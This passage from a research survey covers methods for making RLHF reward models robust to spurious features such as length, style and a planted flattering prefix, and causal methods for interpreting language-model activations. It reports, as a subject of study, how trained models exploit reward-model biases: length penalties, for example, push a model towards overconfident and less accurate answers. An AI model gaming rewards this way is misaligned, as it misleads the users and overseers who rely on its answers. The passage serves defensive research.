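A more direct alternative is to rewrite the worse answer so that it matches the better one in quality but keeps its own style, then label that pair a tie. Srivastava and colleagues tried this, and it did best on reWordBench, which tests whether rewording or irrelevant additions change a model's ranking of answers. Using unrelated questions instead did best on RewardBench, a general test. Every version with neutral pairs beat the one with only quality pairs.

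Crome's main version, which compares two answers directly, scored 87.8% on RewardBench with a 9-billion-parameter model. An ordinary reward model scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds training pairs, scored 82.5%. Crome improved accuracy on reWordBench by up to 9.1 points. However, its Bradley–Terry version scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%.

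The results also depend on the language model that writes the new answers. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a smaller open model, Crome's RewardBench score fell to 85.2%. If the writing model associates length with quality, its rewrites can pass on that bias. Crome's theory assumes that rewrites are perfect and that quality attributes never affect spurious ones, although the researchers say that they can.

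### CausalRM and the divided embedding

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither list. Its model, CausalRM, turns a prompt and an answer into an embedding h, a vector from the last layer of a language model. An encoder like that of a variational autoencoder then maps h to two groups of latent variables. The 128 variables in z_c are meant to represent quality, and the 512 in z_n are meant to represent everything else, such as length and style. The layer that computes the reward receives only z_c.

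An adversary, which is a second small predictor, tries to tell from z_n which answer people chose. The training objective is

L = L_pref + 0.001 KL_c + 0.001 L_rec + 0.001 KL_n − 0.05 L_adv

| Term | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_pref | −log σ(r(z_c of chosen answer) − r(z_c of rejected answer)) | Make z_c predict preferences |
| KL_c | KL divergence of z_c's distribution from a standard normal, added over both answers | Limit the information in z_c |
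| L_rec | Squared error in reconstructing h from z_c and z_n together | Keep the information in h |
| KL_n | The same divergence for z_n | Limit the information in z_n |
| L_adv | −log σ(a(z_n of chosen answer) − a(z_n of rejected answer)), where a is the adversary's score | Remove preference information from z_n |

The adversary adjusts its weights to reduce L_adv. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder changes z_n in the direction that worsens the adversary's predictions.

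Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model, GoalRM, and InfoRM. GoalRM learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers. InfoRM has a single group of latent variables and limits how much information they can carry. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher.

| Test data | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
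|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mathematics, average | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Unfamiliar mathematics, average | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Familiar dialogue, average | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Unfamiliar dialogue, average | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| MATH (familiar) | 60.2 | 56.2 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| ASDiv (unfamiliar mathematics) | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| SHP (unfamiliar dialogue) | 54.2 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 53.9 |

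CausalRM has the best averages but trails the ordinary model on MATH, ASDiv and SHP. Most of its lead on unfamiliar mathematics comes from two of the five sets, where it scores 6.3 and 5.4 points higher than the ordinary model. The two models are within a point of each other on the other three.

Reinforcement learning with CausalRM also produced a better mathematics model. Its final answers on the unfamiliar sets were 89.6% correct, compared with 83.1% after training with the ordinary reward model and 88.5% after training with GoalRM.

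An experiment with edited answers gives more direct causal evidence. The researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged. CausalRM gave the edited solution a lower score in 86.1% of cases, while the ordinary model did so in 65.0%. The reverse edit gave similar results. CausalRM therefore responds more reliably to correctness, but this experiment does not test whether it ignores spurious features.

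To test for flattery, Yang and colleagues added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen training answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data, the prefix had no link to quality. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model, to 59.2%, and by 1.7 points for CausalRM, to 70.6%. On unfamiliar dialogue, the losses were 5.8 and 1.1 points. The prefix sounds agreeable, but it does not endorse the user's beliefs.

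### Where does the planted prefix go?

CausalRM's low sensitivity to the prefix is hard to explain from its objective. The prefix predicts people's choices in the training data, so the adversary can use it just as it can use correctness. L_adv therefore pushes the prefix out of z_n. Reconstruction requires storing the prefix somewhere, and L_pref falls if z_c contains it. Together, the three terms favour moving the prefix into z_c, which sets the reward. Features that do not predict the choice can stay in z_n, but the reward model would have gained little accuracy from using them anyway.

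Only KL_c clearly penalizes storing the prefix in z_c, and it limits all information there, whether causal or spurious. It is also weak, with a weight of 0.001. Suppose a reward model can already pick the better answer in 70% of pairs. If the prefix was added to each answer independently, also using the prefix would lower the average preference loss from 0.61 to 0.33. Storing the prefix in one latent variable, as +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, would add about 3.3 to KL_c for a pair of answers. After weighting, this penalty is 0.0033, less than an eightieth of the reduction in preference loss.

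The researchers removed parts of CausalRM in turn and repeated the prefix test:

| Version | Familiar dialogue | Unfamiliar dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| One group of latent variables | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| No adversary | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| No reconstruction | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No KL_c | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No KL_n | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| Neither KL term | 46.0 | 48.0 |

Removing KL_c lowered the score on familiar dialogue by only half a point, so that term cannot explain most of the resistance to the prefix there. Removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3 points, even though the adversary should directly push the prefix towards z_c. Perhaps the adversary helps by also forcing information about quality out of z_n, which leaves more of it for the reward. It may also make training more stable.

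These comparisons do not show where the models encoded the prefix. Most versions have no matching dialogue score after training on clean data, so a general loss of accuracy can't be distinguished from greater dependence on the prefix. The version with one group of latent variables has exactly the same scores as InfoRM on every set, which suggests they are the same model. InfoRM's information limit had a weight of 0.1, a hundred times CausalRM's, so this version may differ from CausalRM in more than the split of the latent variables.

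The results for length support the adversary more clearly. When correct mathematics answers were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards was 0.03 with the full model and 0.13 without the adversary. But answers of different lengths may also differ in other ways. A stricter test would add only the prefix or some padding to an answer and measure the change in score. Training a classifier to detect the prefix from z_c alone would test whether z_c contains information about it.

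Yang and colleagues also prove that quality factors can be recovered, but CausalRM's training does not enforce the conditions the proof requires. The theorem requires several environments in which only the spurious factors change, and a z_c whose distribution is the same in all of them. CausalRM's loss uses no environment labels. The theorem also assumes that spurious factors give no further information about the reward once quality is known. The planted prefix violates this assumption if quality doesn't fully determine people's choices, because the researchers placed the prefix according to those choices.

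### What each remedy must know

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines what information would be enough to separate valid factors from spurious ones. One option is a recorded proxy for the spurious factor, such as length. The paper's method, CARD, keeps the latent variables that are independent of that proxy. This has the same drawback as the unconditional penalty, because it discards any quality factor correlated with length.

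The other option is to use several labellers with different biases. Ng and colleagues prove that if each labeller's reward is a linear function of the latent factors, and those functions vary enough, the factors that all the labellers use can be recovered as a block. For this block to contain exactly the valid factors, every labeller must use all of the valid factors, and no spurious factor may influence every labeller. If all the labellers prefer long answers, the method can't distinguish length from a valid factor. This limit also applies to CausalRM, which treats the preferences as coming from a single source.

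| Method | What people must supply or assume | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of Wang and colleagues | The spurious feature and its value for every answer | Features nobody listed |
| Crome | Quality attributes and a language model that can change them separately | Bias in the attributes or rewrites |
| CausalRM | No list, but an assumption that training separates quality from spurious features | Spurious features that predict preferences |
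| CARD | A stand-in for the spurious feature | Loss of quality factors correlated with it |

Using knowledge of the spurious feature did not always give a better result. In Yang and colleagues' prefix test on familiar dialogue, their version of the penalty scored 67.1%, compared with 70.6% for CausalRM. Ng and colleagues tested CARD on another planted agreement phrase, varying how closely the phrase correlated with correctness in the test data. CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for the penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

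People can also supply the missing information by giving a reason when they state a preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so any feature that differs between them could explain the choice. Its method, ReCouPLe, also trains on a short written reason for the choice. A reason such as "This one is correct" indicates which feature mattered, provided it is accurate.

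### One bias in place of another

A correction that reduces length bias can make a model worse in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Reinforcement learning without the penalty caused neither change. A likely reason is that short answers leave less room to express doubt, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores.

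Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the correct reward for every answer. In their proof, the reward model and test set stay the same, and the outcome changes only because reinforcement learning starts from a different language model. High accuracy on prefixed test pairs therefore cannot show that a language model trained with CausalRM will avoid other shortcuts.

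None of the 30 surveyed correction methods, including the penalty, Crome and CARD, had enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The survey recommends using each corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy.

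## Explaining language models by their causal factors

Test scores alone could not show which features of an answer a reward model had learned to reward. To find out which features a language model uses, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a text. They often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations at one layer. If a probe can tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, the activations contain information that predicts sentiment, but this doesn't establish that the model represents sentiment or relies on it.

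Concepts in real texts are correlated, so a probe for one concept can succeed by detecting another. Suppose half of 1,000 reviews are about books and half about electronics, and 90% of the book reviews but only 10% of the electronics reviews are favourable. If a layer records only the topic, a sentiment probe will learn to predict "favourable" for books and will be right 90% of the time. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on reviews in which sentiment and topic are independent, which would expose the mistake. If the layer records both concepts but later layers use only the topic, this check would not reveal the problem. The probe would detect sentiment, but changing the sentiment in that layer would not affect the model's output.

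### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) studies confounded explanations of image classifiers. In its example, cars and bicycles often appear together in photographs, with a correlation of 0.8. A bicycle detector that ignores cars will still report bicycles more often when a car is present, so an explanation based on correlation will wrongly include cars among the reasons for its answers. Editing the cars out of the photographs would show that they don't affect those answers.

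Their graph has arrows from each concept to the image and from the image to the classifier's output, and hidden causes may link the concepts. For a concept C that is present (1) or absent (0), an image I and a classifier f, the causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I)|do(C=1)] − E[f(I)|do(C=0)]

Conditioning gives a different quantity, E[f(I)|C=1] − E[f(I)|C=0], which also includes the influence of every concept correlated with C.

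To compare the two, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and made colour correlate with orientation. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true effect of colour on each classifier. They also tested TCAV, a popular method that looks for a direction in the classifier's activations that represents a concept.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Conditional difference | TCAV | Estimate from generated pictures |
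|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

In the first row, the classifier ignored colour, but both correlational measures gave colour some importance. The conditional difference mainly reflects how the researchers coloured the bars and gives very little information about the classifiers. If both orientations are equally common, a classifier that never used colour would have conditional differences of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the four rows, close to the measured values.

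The last column shows estimates that don't require redrawing the pictures. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that also receives the concept and the class as inputs. They generated pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept input, then averaged the change in the classifier's output. A version that started from real pictures was less accurate, giving 0.30 instead of 0.58 for the most biased data. The generator can also learn the confounding, for instance by drawing a car whenever it has to draw a bicycle.

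### Three levels of evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw conclusions about language models without strong enough evidence. Following Pearl, the paper sorts claims into three levels and illustrates them with a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
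|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces refusals |
| Interventional | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change works on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in this case | It would work on other prompts |

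Probes and written descriptions of when an internal feature becomes active give correlational evidence, even if the descriptions predict the feature's activity well. Removing a component and observing a change in behaviour is an intervention, but it does not show that the component is the only mechanism, because another component may be able to produce the same behaviour.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. A language model assigned a level to each method and each claim, and seven models then repeated the classification. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. This figure depends heavily on how the scheme classifies ordinary phrases. For example, it places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, although many researchers use the word to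 mean only that a probe can detect something. Excluding claims that exceeded the evidence only because of conventional wording lowers the figure to 47%. Agreement among the models was moderate, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues warn against treating the result as a measure of how reliable the findings are.

Moving from interventions to counterfactuals is also easier with a language model than in medicine. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with the same random numbers and change one activation. The second run shows what the model would have done on that prompt if that activation had been different. It is harder to answer counterfactual questions about concepts, such as what the model would have written if the review in its prompt had been unfavourable but otherwise the same.

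### An exact intervention on an unknown concept

Setting an activation is an intervention, so its measured effect on the output is not confounded, as it could be in an observational study. However, it remains unclear which concept the researcher has changed.

A common intervention is steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the output in some direction. Researchers can obtain the vector by subtracting the average activation for unfavourable reviews from the average for favourable ones. In the example of 1,000 reviews, let s be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let t be 1 for books and −1 for electronics. Suppose the activation is

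h = s a + t b

where the vectors a and b represent sentiment and topic. Among favourable reviews the average of t is 0.8, and among unfavourable ones it is −0.8. The difference between the average activations is therefore 2a + 1.6b, so the "sentiment" vector moves topic 80% as far as sentiment. Adding it may reliably make the output more cheerful, but the experiment cannot show how much of the change comes from topic.

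The back-door formula corrects this if every review has a topic label. The difference between favourable and unfavourable reviews is 2a for both books and electronics, so averaging over the topics gives a vector for sentiment alone. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues note that if sentiment never varies separately from topic, no analysis of those texts can separate the two.

### Sparse autoencoders

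Researchers often do not know in advance which concepts to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for them without labels. An SAE turns an activation vector h into a much longer vector z of features, most of which are zero, and a decoder D reconstructs h from them. A standard objective is to minimise

E[‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The long vector reflects the idea that a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few of them active in any one text.

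This objective can favour one feature for a combination of concepts over a separate feature for each. Suppose sentiment and topic have directions of length 1 at right angles, and both are active with strength 1. Two separate features add 2 to the penalty. A single feature of length 1 for "favourable book review", pointing halfway between the two directions, needs a strength of √2 and adds only about 1.41. The penalty is lower whenever the concepts occur together, so correlation between them makes the objective favour the combined feature more strongly.

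SAE features also depend on the training run. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, cite several studies in which SAEs trained on the same activations learned materially different features when the random initialization or number of features changed. They attribute this to the training objective, which uses activations from a single layer and doesn't account for how the model computes or uses them.

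The causal role of a feature, as measured by removing it, also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared features that respond to a single word, which are easy to match across SAEs. Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But results differed between SAEs trained with different recipes, even on the same language model. With one published family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its former rank 96% to 98% of the time, while features from two other families were harder to replace.

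### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies sparsity to changes between texts, without needing labels for which concepts changed. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes the appeal, colour and texture but not the shape or object.

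A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac, so the difference between two texts is Δh = AΔc. A linear encoder r estimates the concept changes and a linear decoder q reconstructs Δh from them. Training minimises

E‖Δh − q(r(Δh))‖², subject to E‖r(Δh)‖₀ ≤ β

Here ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and β limits their average number. In practice, the program limits the sum of absolute values instead, because a count has no useful gradient.

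An example with two concepts shows why the limit helps. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic, and a third in both. A correct code has 1.33 non-zero entries on average. A code that records the sum and difference of the two changes has two non-zero entries for almost every pair, so a limit of β = 1.33 rules it out.

The theorem guarantees that the learned variables match the changing concepts, up to order and scale, if the following conditions hold:

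- The activations are linear in the concepts, and the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent.
- The pairs in which any given concept stays fixed must together include changes in all the others.
- When several concepts change, the sizes of their changes vary continuously and have no exact linear relationship.
- The code has one entry for each changing concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

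The second condition fails if sentiment and topic always change together. The correct code then has two non-zero entries for every pair, but so does a code that uses their sum and difference, so sparsity cannot distinguish the two codes. The data must contain some pairs that differ only in topic and some that differ only in sentiment. If sentiment never changes without topic, a code can add any multiple of the sentiment change to its topic variable without becoming less sparse. The decoder compensates by mixing topic into the steering vector for sentiment.

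The directions must be linearly independent, so the number of changing concepts cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the activations. A small set of edited phrases can easily meet this condition. Joshi and colleagues suggest that users can pair texts at random, but two unrelated web pages may differ in a great many ways. If language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions (an assumption used to justify SAEs), random pairs could violate the condition.

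In experiments with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE had a higher mean correlation coefficient with the labelled concepts than any ordinary SAE. The table shows six of the eight data sets.

| Data | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two word-level concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated word-level concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
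| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Short biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The gain is by far the largest on the correlated concepts. But each pair in that set changes only one concept, so the differences within pairs already separate the two concepts, and the test does not come close to the case where the theorem fails. The method's lead over ordinary SAEs is smaller on the four sets of natural text, where probes trained with labels do better than both methods.

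Better recovery generally went with more accurate steering. Accuracy was measured by how closely the steering vector matched the true difference between texts that differed in one concept. A vector learned from occupation words for changing English to French also worked better on household words than the SAEs' vectors did. However, when Joshi and colleagues gave the code more entries than there were changing concepts, steering became more accurate even though the correlation with the labels fell substantially.

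### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive what activations should contain from the way language models learn. They assume that hidden discrete concepts z₁, …, z_ℓ, such as tense or sentiment, produce both the text so far, x, and the next token, y. The concepts may depend on one another in any way. The language model predicts the next token from the inner product of an activation vector f(x) and a vector g(y) for each token. The theorem states that, approximately,

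f(x) ≈ A[log p(z₁|x); …; log p(z_ℓ|x)] + b

Each block in the brackets lists the log-probabilities of all the values of one concept, given the text. The activations are therefore a linear mixture of these log-probabilities, and the task is to undo the mixture.

The result needs three conditions. The token vectors must differ in enough directions to cover the whole activation space. The text so far must almost completely determine the concepts. As it does so, the distribution of the concepts must become nearly the same whichever token comes next. Liu and colleagues consider this last condition natural because most tokens relate to only a few concepts, but even one related concept is enough to break it. For example, "bonjour" and "hello" imply very different probabilities for the language of a text, even if they reveal little about its tense or topic.

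The method, ConCA, uses a linear encoder, usually followed by a normalisation step to limit overfitting, and a linear decoder. It minimises

E[‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² + α S(g̃(ẑ))]

where f̂ is the reconstruction, ẑ estimates the log-probabilities, S is a sparsity penalty and α is its weight. The function g̃ stands in for the exponential, which turns log-probabilities back into probabilities but makes training unstable. An ordinary SAE penalty would push ẑ towards zero, and a log-probability of zero means that the concept value is certain. ConCA instead favours codes in which few values have a high probability.

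The theorem describes the mixture but does not guarantee that ConCA can undo it. For that, Liu and colleagues rely on sparsity and on older results that apply under further conditions. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice, especially when concepts outnumber activation dimensions.

ConCA was trained on 200 million tokens and tested on five language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The main test used 27 counterfactual text pairs, each differing in one concept, and a linear classifier that estimated the log-probability of each concept. The best version of ConCA had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with these estimates, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. This comparison favors ConCA because the estimates are a linear function of the activations, and ConCA's features are nearly linear too. SAE features are zero for most texts,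 so they cannot follow such a function closely even if they detect the concept.

The other tests used the learned features as inputs to simple classifiers. On 113 data sets with 4 to 128 training examples, ConCA often scored higher than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant. It led more consistently on eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance through translation or inserted letters. None of these experiments changed a ConCA feature inside a language model, so they do not show that the model uses the recovered concepts.

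### Known concepts that correlate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested both recovery and steering on sentences with known concepts. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences to create a chosen correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and science. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

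Probes matched the labels best until the correlation reached 0.9, although their scores began to decline at about 0.5. The SSAE's score stayed steady even at a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues say the SSAE's theory predicts this, but the theorem does not cover concepts that always change together. The score probably stayed steady because only two values were tied to each other. Even if every positive sentence is about science and every science sentence is positive, two news sentences can still differ in sentiment, one neutral and the other negative.

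The SAEs separated the concepts well on the usual correlational measures. Most features responded to only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier usually needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

Steering gave a much worse result. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes at the final layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. The table shows average selectivity, which is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in the values of all other concepts.

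| Method | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard SAE | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K SAE | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.5 means that the side effects together are twice as large as the intended effect. For sentiment, they are spread over eight values of the other concepts, so the average side effect is a quarter of the intended one. This is less severe than it seems from the raw score, but it still matters to someone who wants to change only sentiment.

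Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 clearly lowered selectivity in only one of the six comparisons and clearly raised it in two. Correlated training data therefore cannot be the main cause of the side effects. One possible cause is that the features that best detect a concept in the input may not control it in the output, as earlier work cited by Mueller and colleagues found. Another is the size of the intervention, because five times the maximum pushes activations far outside their normal range.

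Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Any linear system passes this test, so passing it doesn't show that the features are separate. The vector 2a + 1.6b from the review example would pass, although it moves both sentiment and topic. To find out whether features are separate, researchers have to measure what each feature does to the other concepts.

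### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers doubt that recovering true factors should be the aim. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues think interpretability researchers should choose tasks related to a practical goal and judge methods by their results on those tasks. For example, a company can use a probe that detects harmful requests even if the probe does not track a unique internal variable. Probes, steering vectors and concepts extracted from a chess program have all been useful without a proof of identifiability.

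Several of the results above support this view. The SSAE with extra entries steered better while matching the labels less well. Dhor and Chen's results also show that an identifiable quantity is not necessarily useful for explaining behaviour. They prove that certain numbers describing how activations change from layer to layer can be recovered from data, except for their order. But the associated directions were worse at predicting the effects of removing model components than principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most.

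Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail in actual use. The sentiment probe that had learned only the topic was right 90% of the time, and more tests on similar reviews would not have revealed the mistake. They also cite SAE-based probes that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. With an identifiability theorem, a researcher knows which condition to check beforehand, such as whether sentiment ever varies within a topic. They concede that nobody has yet tested whether this approach predicts failures.

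Specifying the task narrows the disagreement, because different tasks need different degrees of separation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier needs the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture, since it can undo the mixture. Steering may need only a block of related variables that is separate from the rest, while editing a particular piece of knowledge needs each variable on its own. They leave open which degree of separation is enough in practice.
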